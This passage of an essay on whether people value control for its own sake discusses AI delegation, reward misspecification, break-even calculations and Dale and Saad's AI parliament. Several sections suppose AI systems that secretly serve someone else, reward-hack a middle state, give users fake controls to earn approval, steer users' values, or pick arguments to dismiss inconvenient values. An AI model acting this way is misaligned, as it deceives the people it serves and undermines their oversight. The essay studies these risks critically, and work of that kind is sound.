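If her desire disappeared completely, it would have depended on distrust, a false hope or an old association, and Brandt would call it irrational. If it only weakened, so that she would give up £1 a round to keep the pick but no longer £4, he would call it irrational to the extent that it had weakened. If it stayed as strong as before, his test would give her no reason to drop it, however much it cost her.

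The shapes experiment suggests that the desire for control can persist despite ordinary information about how good a delegate is. But reading a number on a screen is much less vivid than what Brandt had in mind, and the experimenters didn't ask participants to reflect on where the desire came from.

Reflecting on the origin of the desire might even strengthen it. A woman who realises that she values her independence because her father was domineering may decide that he taught her how much it matters.

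### Objections to the test

Repetition can weaken a desire without teaching the person anything. In a comment on *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, a reader describes chewing M&Ms and spitting them out for 15 minutes a day. After three days, the reader no longer liked chocolate much, and didn't start eating it again for more than a year. This is only an anecdote, and chewing chocolate is not the same as thinking about it. But if repeated thoughts could have a similar effect, a desire might fade under Brandt's therapy because the person was tired of the subject.

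A desire could also survive for a bad reason. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper distinguishes two readings of the test. On the first, a desire is rational because it survives, whatever the reason. On the second, survival is a sign that the desire was already rational. The first reading would make a phobia rational if it was stubborn enough, and Leonard's fear of locomotives may have been that stubborn. The second avoids this result but needs another account of what makes a desire rational.

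The test may also condemn too much, since almost any learned desire could conceivably fade with enough thought. As Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the therapy would actually diminish it. Piper answers that this is no real distinction, because the effects of therapy that nobody has undergone are still only conceivable. That seems too quick, since a glass that would break if dropped differs from one that would not, even if both stay on the shelf. But Piper is right that Brandt's reply makes the test hard to use, because people who have not had the therapy can only guess at its results.

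Velleman raises a deeper problem with Brandt's proposal to change the meaning of "good" slightly but let it go on guiding people's choices as before. He objects that people now try to pursue what is good in the ordinary sense. If they pursued whatever satisfied the new definition instead, they would be running their lives differently, and they would need a reason to do so. The woman with the shapes could accept that her desire to choose would fade after a month of therapy and still ask why she should give it up today, since a prediction about what she would want isn't a reason to change now.

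These objections count against using the test to define which desires are rational, but it can still provide evidence, particularly if the woman also says afterwards whether she welcomes the result. Someone whose phobia survived would probably still want to be rid of it. A mother whose love for her son had faded because she spent months picturing his faults might want that love back. If the woman with the shapes lost her desire to choose and felt she had only lost a habit that had left her worse off, she would have good reason not to return to it.

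### Whether most values are subgoals

A sceptic could argue that people endorse the desire for control as an end only because they misunderstand their own motives. The blogger Peter McCluskey takes a general view of this kind in *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023). He thinks people tend to exaggerate how many of their goals are ends in themselves, and that most human values are means to a few more basic goals. In his view, people want wealth, prestige and safety largely because they value their own empowerment.

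This could be true of people who doubt a delegate but feel that doubt as just a wish to decide for themselves. The view explains less well why people kept picking shapes themselves when the algorithm would have won them more money.

McCluskey is unsure how to classify sex. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but people often want sex as an end. He suspects that whether they treat it as an end depends on their culture, and he accepts that human values don't divide neatly into means and ends. He still claims that virtually all uniquely human values are instrumental. That claim would not settle whether the desire for control is instrumental, because pigeons, rats and monkeys also seem to like having a choice.

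Explaining most values as subgoals also risks confusing the origin of a desire with a person's reason for having it now. Even if empowerment explains why people came to want prestige, they may now want it for its own sake, as Mill's miser wants money.

An experiment could help decide between these views. Every week for several months, a program with a better investment record than the participants would invest a small amount of real money for each of them, unless they paid to make the decision themselves. One group would review the program's results in detail each week. Another would spend the same time thinking about their own decisions without seeing the program's results, which would show whether repetition alone was enough to weaken the desire for control. Partway through, the program would do badly for a while and then recover.

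If people want to decide only as a means, they should not miss deciding, and the amount they pay should fall towards zero as they come to trust the program, rise when it does badly and fall again when it recovers. If they value deciding for its own sake, the amount should level off above zero even when they trust the program completely. To test whether they endorse this desire, the experimenter could then offer them a free course that would stop them minding when the program decides. Among people who kept paying, those who signed up for the course would have a desire like Yudkowsky's taste for chocolate, while those who turned it down, knowing what the desire costs and how it probably arose, would be treating control more as the mother treats her love for her son. They might still answer differently about investments than about marriage or work, where an experimenter could hardly ask them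 to let a program decide.

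## An aligned AI that must decide whether control is a means or an end

Someone who keeps making her own investments even though it costs her money, and turns down a course that would stop her wanting to, is asking to keep those decisions. A human adviser could respect her wishes, but the designers of an AI system that acts for millions of people need a general policy, and the right policy depends on whether those people want control as a means or as an end. An aligned system reliably serves its alignment target, the values or preferences its designers want it to serve, but the designers still have to decide how the wish for control fits into that target.

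### What people may lose by deciding for themselves

People who insist on making their own decisions may lose influence as well as money. If other people do better by letting AI systems decide for them, influence will gradually shift to those people.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starts from a more hopeful argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI system with its own goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI system, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the system, so humans should keep 99 per cent.

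This works only if humans can copy whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it.

Christiano thinks the assumption is roughly true but lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people care about things other than long-run influence. If the AI system used all its resources to gain influence and humans used only a tenth of theirs, the system might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. People may also have scruples about how they gain resources, which a competitor without scruples could exploit. Wanting to make their own decisions could also put people at a disadvantage, since an investor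 who approves every trade will be slower than one who lets an AI system trade all night.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, pressed this point in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that a system that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that works out her real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned systems could exploit her errors. Christiano replied that he had broad wishes in mind, such as the user's wish that the system make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. A system could respect that wish without asking her about each trade. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes to argue that such systems were safe, and on much broader ones to argue that they could compete.

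People give up less by keeping final authority than by making every decision themselves. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, for example, their values direct his work. Carlsmith expects AI systems eventually to outcompete humans at almost every kind of work, presumably including most decision-making, but he thinks human values could still direct what the systems do. People who want control only as a means would lose nothing under this arrangement, but those who want to make decisions themselves would lose something even if the systems served all their other values perfectly.

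Carlsmith adds that some values are inherently a competitive disadvantage, even if it is easy to build AI systems that serve them. But people do not always have to match their competitors. Christiano notes that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. If a law required every company to leave certain decisions to a person, no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by doing so, though it might still fall behind companies abroad.

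### Means mistaken for ends, and ends for means

An AI system usually has to infer what people want from what they choose, and the same choice can have different reasons. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant faces the same problem when Alice refuses to delegate a decision, since she may enjoy deciding or may only expect a better result.

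Common ways of training AI systems do not resolve this. Trainers often show people two short sequences of behaviour and ask which is better. The standard method assumes that people judged only what happened in each sequence, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each sequence is a single step, a system trained this way can learn to reward a situation for everything it is likely to lead to, rather than for what is good about the situation itself.

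They use a simple example to show how much harm this can do. A system moves between three states. It earns 0 points per step in the common state, −1 in a middle state that stands for a means, and M in a final state that stands for the end. Each step it tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with probability ε. From the middle state, it can either stay or move on to the final state, from which it always returns to the common state.

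Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A system that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose its designers mistakenly reward the middle state with 5 points because it leads to a good state. Under the mistaken reward, moving on earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5 per step. The system stays there forever and, by the true score, loses a point at every step.

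With these numbers, any reward above about 1 for the middle state would have the same effect. The mistake does so much damage because the system can rarely reach the final state but can stay in the middle one indefinitely. If ε were 0.5, moving on would earn about 26 points per step even by the mistaken score, and the system would do what its designers wanted. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an AI agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It had learned to value the top rung, so it stayed there and never got the key.

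If control is only a means, an assistant that treats it as an end could make the same kind of mistake. It might keep asking its user to choose between nearly identical flights because it counts each choice she makes as a success. She would soon notice the wasted time and complain.

The reverse mistake is harder to notice. Suppose Alice loves vegetables, but her assistant thinks she eats them only for her health, so it gives her healthy ice cream instead. Her health improves, and the assistant has no sign that anything is wrong. Similarly, if Alice wants to decide for its own sake but her assistant thinks she only wants good results, it may take over her decisions and get her better results. Nothing it measures would show what she had lost, so its designers would need to ask her.

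Her approval at the time may not show it either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had the potential for severe harm of these kinds, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than usual.

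Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what people want, but also that people may have a strong wish to defer. They do not treat deferring as harmful in itself. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI model later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This could mean they cared about speaking for themselves, though they might have felt differently if the messages had been better received.

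### When to leave a decision with the person

An AI system that can't tell whether control is a means or an end still has to act. Suppose that a woman's own choice of job would be worth 80 to her and the system's choice would be worth 100. If control is an end, making the choice herself is worth another 50. Let p be the probability that control is an end. Leaving the decision with her is worth 80 + 50p on average, and taking it over is worth 100. The two are equal when

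80 + 50p = 100, so p = 0.4.

The system should leave the decision with her if p is above 0.4, even if control is more likely to be a means than an end.

In the earlier example of a debunking argument, a woman's confidence that control is good in itself fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when she learned that selection could explain her feeling whether or not it was correct. A system that shared her confidence would leave the decision with her before and after the argument. If the job it chose for her were worth 110 instead of 100, the break-even point would be 0.6, and the argument would give the system a reason to choose for her. If choosing for herself were worth at most 15, as might be the case when choosing insurance, the system should choose for her however sure it was that control is an end.

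This calculation puts good results and control on a common scale, which Dale and Saad identify as a difficulty for any method that averages over moral views. A rival method, My Favourite Theory, avoids the difficulty by following whichever view is most probable. If p were 0.45, that method would have the system take over, because control would more likely be only a means, whereas averaging favours leaving the decision with her. My Favourite Theory ignores how much is at stake, a serious weakness here. It would let a system take over even if there were a 49 per cent chance that control mattered far more than the difference between the jobs.

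The calculation has also assumed so far that the system is loyal. Suppose that there is a probability d that it secretly serves someone else, and that its choice would then be worth nothing to her. Taking over is now worth 100(1 − d), and the break-even point is

p = 0.4 − 2d.

A 10 per cent risk of disloyalty halves the break-even point to 0.2. At 20 per cent, the break-even point falls to zero, and she should keep the decision even if control is only a means. The system shouldn't estimate this risk itself, because a disloyal system would report a risk of zero.

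Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that someone should be willing to delegate every possible decision to a system only if it is almost perfectly aligned with her. Once she learned what it believed and wanted, she would have to agree with how it ranked any two options. But it can make sense to delegate one kind of decision to a much less trustworthy system.

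One of their examples is a bet on rain. Suppose a timid forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain when it is certain to rain and 40 per cent when it is certain to stay dry. A woman who has no idea whether it will rain should let the forecaster decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price. If she heard the forecast, she would sometimes disagree with the decision, because at a high price the forecaster would refuse a bet certain to win. The forecaster still never does worse than she would on her own, but this is no reason to let it choose her job. Likewise, an AI system should not treat permission to book her travel as permission to run her life. In surveys, people are already more willing to hand over travel than emotional support.

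Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable system may face different decisions than its user would have, because it may have options she lacks, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating people. A system that chooses well among her usual options could still do harm with these additional ones.

It also matters whether she can take the decision back. Suppose that she faces a similar choice in each of two years, and that by the second year everyone will know whether control is an end for her. If she makes the first choice herself, the system can still take over the second if control turns out to be only a means. Her two choices are then worth

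80 + 50p + 130p + 100(1 − p) = 180 + 80p.

If the system takes over in the first year and she can't get the decision back, perhaps because she is out of practice or someone else now depends on the arrangement, the two choices are worth 200. The break-even point falls to 0.25, or to about 0.11 with a 10 per cent risk of disloyalty in both years. Over ten years with a loyal system, it would be about 0.06. If she could easily take the decision back after the first year, it would stay at 0.4.

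Leaving a decision with the person can also have irreversible consequences. A patient who refuses treatment for a fast-growing tumour may not get another chance to accept it. The calculation therefore most strongly favours leaving a decision with the person when she can recover from a bad choice but would struggle to regain her authority, such as over how to run her finances or bring up her children.

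### Debunking arguments inside an AI system

A system could also change its view of p by studying the evolutionary arguments itself. The effect on its behaviour would depend on its alignment target. Dale and Saad distinguish psychological, procedural and normative targets.

A psychological target consists of people's preferences, either as they are or as they would be with full information. If a woman wants to decide and doesn't care why she wants to, a system that serves her actual preferences can ignore the evolutionary explanation. A system that serves the preferences she would have with full information has to predict whether learning the explanation would change her mind. She might also want the system to consider the best available evidence, in which case the explanation would be relevant even to a system that serves her actual preferences.

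A procedural target is the outcome of a procedure, such as a referendum or a method of combining everyone's preferences. Debunking arguments could change how people vote, and Dale and Saad point out that such arguments could also affect whose preferences count. For example, a procedure might exclude preferences that prejudice has thoroughly shaped. Applied to control, the same reasoning could have the strange result that a vote on how much to let AI systems decide excludes the people who most want to keep deciding, on the grounds that their desire has a suspect origin.

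A normative target is a standard such as benefiting people or doing what the correct moral theory requires. Debunking arguments could remove control from the list of things that benefit people, or reduce its weight. They could also make a system take more views seriously, because it would have less reason to dismiss unfamiliar ones if it were less sure of its values.

Designers can't safely hide these debunking arguments from a system. Dale and Saad expect a capable system to find or reconstruct them, and it might infer from their absence from its training that they would have given it good reason to change its values. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since it could lose almost all its values. The remaining option is to train it to respond to only some arguments, which creates a risk that Dale and Saad call value tampering, where a system that would prefer values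 that are easier to satisfy could look for arguments against the inconvenient ones.

An aligned AI could have a motive to dismiss the human wish for control, because respecting it means waiting, explaining and sometimes accepting a worse result. The AI might study why people evolved to want control but never ask why they evolved to want comfort, even though selection explains the wish for comfort at least as well. Its choice of arguments would then be biased, even if every argument it accepted was reasonable.

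Dale and Saad therefore think systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. A safe system could become dangerous by responding wrongly to a debunking argument, and a correct response would not fix a system that was already dangerous. They also want people to be able to correct the system's mistakes, which is easier if it has not yet acted on them.

To achieve this, they propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral and philosophical outlooks. One member might be a utilitarian, for example, and another might hold common-sense moral views. The parliament could act only with a high level of agreement, and people could replace its members. If an argument persuaded one member that control was worthless, it would probably fail to persuade another, so the parliament would do nothing.

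Suppose a parliament of three must agree unanimously before it takes over a type of decision, and each member has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly voting to do so. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time. If shared training causes them all to make the same errors, all three will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, which is no better than a single system. Dale and Saad's illustration uses three copies of GPT-4, trained further to have different outlooks, and these might share more errors than their stated views suggest.

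They acknowledge that a parliament suits cases where waiting is safer than acting, which is not true in combat or on a motorway. If the members can't agree, the decision also stays with whoever already makes it, which may be an AI system that has taken over from people. Designers should therefore require agreement for the system to keep a decision as well as to take one.

### Who gains if people give up the wish to decide

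A company that sells AI agents earns more if its customers delegate more, so it would benefit if they came to believe that their wish to decide was an illusion. A disloyal AI system would benefit even more. This doesn't make the argument for that belief wrong. But if a company would promote the argument whether or not it was sound, the company's confidence is no evidence for it. Sceptics use the same reasoning against the belief that control is good, so they should accept it here too.

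This kind of persuasion could also work through a loyal system. Christiano points out that if a system serves whatever a person wants, someone can redirect it by changing what she wants. He worries that some ideas may be easier to spread than others, regardless of their merit. "Your wish to decide is just an evolved reflex" is a simple message, but explaining that selection can produce a desire for something as an end takes much longer.

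Even without an ulterior motive, AI systems may influence what people want. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models on questions from simulated users. Some users asked a model to make an important life decision for them and said they would act on its answer. The models scored 39.2 per cent on average for leaving the decision with the user. They typically hesitated but then made a recommendation. Other users had an odd priority, such as caring about palindromes, that conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. The models averaged 42.1 per cent for respecting that priority and not steering the user towards the ordinary benefit.

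Anthropic's models did best at leaving decisions with users, at 59.5 per cent, but worst at respecting unusual values, at 25.1 per cent. Models from xAI showed the opposite pattern, at 17.8 and 52.0 per cent. A model can therefore leave a decision with someone while pushing that person towards different values. The test used single exchanges, which one AI model wrote and another graded. A good friend might also question a plan to give up money for a palindrome. But wanting to make a decision oneself, at a financial loss and for no visible benefit, would look odd in much the same way.

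An honest system should still correct factual mistakes. If a woman plays her daughter's birthday in the lottery because she thinks those numbers are more likely to win, the system should tell her the odds, which she can check. She would find it harder to check a claim that her wish to run her own life has no authority. Brandt's test, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, would be easy to abuse if an AI system chose which facts she saw and how vividly to describe them. A reasonable safeguard would bar a system from taking over a person's decision because of a change of mind the system had caused, at least until that person had heard the other side from someone with nothing to gain.

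### Whether the feeling of control would be enough

A system that accepted the substitution claim, that people really want the relief of feeling in control, might make a decision for someone while letting her believe it was still hers. Dummy settings show that this can satisfy people as long as they believe the settings work. A system that learned from users' approval might even learn to do this by itself, because a fake control would earn the same approval as a real one and leave the system free to pick the best option.

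Suppose feeling in control is worth 15 to the woman choosing a job. If letting the system choose would take that feeling away, the advantage of taking over is only 5, and the break-even point falls from 0.4 to 0.1. A fake control would give her the feeling anyway and bring the break-even point back to 0.4. So the deception would comfort her, but it would also remove one of the system's reasons to leave the choice with her.

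It might also lead her to blame herself for results she had not caused, as some people with random news feed settings did. She would believe she could stop a disloyal system when she could not.

Consent can make an illusion of control acceptable. A woman who knows that a game is rigged to let her win can still enjoy playing it, and someone with severe anxiety might agree in advance to a reassuring button that does nothing. But an AI that gave someone such a button without asking would be assuming that the person wanted only the feeling of control, when they may want actual control.

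### How a loyal system could leave people with less control

People could lose control gradually even if nobody deceived them and an AI system did exactly what they intended, because what people want depends partly on what happens to them, including the suggestions they receive. When the system recommends the best option to someone, it also makes that option more familiar and easier to choose. She picks it more often, which raises the system's estimate of the probability that she wants it, so the system recommends it again. Eventually she may hardly consider anything else. She intended each choice and felt in control throughout, but she is now less able to take her life in a different direction.

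Small effects can add up quickly. Suppose that a woman is equally likely to choose any of four kinds of work, and a system repeatedly suggests one of them. If each suggestion makes her one percentage point more likely to choose it, the probability rises from 25 to 75 per cent after 50 suggestions. If the system then measured her preferences, it would find a strong preference that it had largely created.

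Skills can fade in the same way. Michael Schrage of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy argues that each delegated decision transfers a little human agency to a machine, and that working with AI agents strengthens some abilities and lets others wither. People can lose some skills without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which people can safely forget if they have satellite navigation. The ability to judge whether a system is serving them well is more important, because people need it to know when to take a decision back.

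One possible remedy is to have a system track people's ability to pursue different goals separately from their satisfaction, and penalise any action that reduces that ability. Otherwise the system might repeatedly trade a little of people's ability for a little more satisfaction, until they could hardly pursue different goals at all. A system that understood people's values perfectly might protect this ability without a penalty, because people value it, but one that underestimated the value of control even slightly could make the same small mistake thousands of times.

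People often want to make commitments that close off many other lives, such as getting married or training as a surgeon. An AI strictly penalized for any loss of options would get in their way, and would itself be overruling their decisions. It would do better to protect their ability to change course when they want to, and to warn them before a choice they could not undo.

### The case for overriding the wish

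The case for taking decisions away from people is strongest when their choices could seriously harm someone else. If a father insists on choosing his daughter's treatment, she may die as a result, and he may lose his peace of mind. If natural selection gave people a crude liking for choice because careful calculation was too hard, an AI that can do the calculation has some reason to ignore that liking when it leads to worse outcomes. Similarly, people don't usually defend their fear of flying by saying that fear was once useful.

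*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, goes much further and argues for giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions, but only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. It says they should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than locking in people's current values.

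Dale and Saad would let systems respond to moral arguments too, but they want the systems to change slowly and be easy to correct, because a persuasive bad argument could do enormous damage. Systems could also examine moral arguments and present their conclusions without having the authority to act on them. People would then get much of the benefit of better reasoning, though more slowly, and could still reject a conclusion.

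Taking over is easiest to justify when a person has no time to decide well. Suppose a driver has half a second to avoid a crash, and her own reaction would be worth 0 and automatic braking 100. If control is worth 50 as an end, the car should brake for her even if p is 1. The break-even point for disloyalty is also high, since the system would still do better than her on average if it had a 40 per cent chance of failing to brake. She can keep some control over when the system takes over by deciding beforehand whether to buy a car with automatic braking.

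Choosing a job takes weeks, so the system has time to ask the job seeker whether she wants it to choose for her, advise her or stay out of the decision. Her answer may be mistaken, and a company that wants her business has a reason to have its system word the question in a way that skews her answer. But she has evidence about how much she wants to decide for herself, which the system can't get by looking at how her choices turn out. Asking also gives her a say in how much of the decision to give up.
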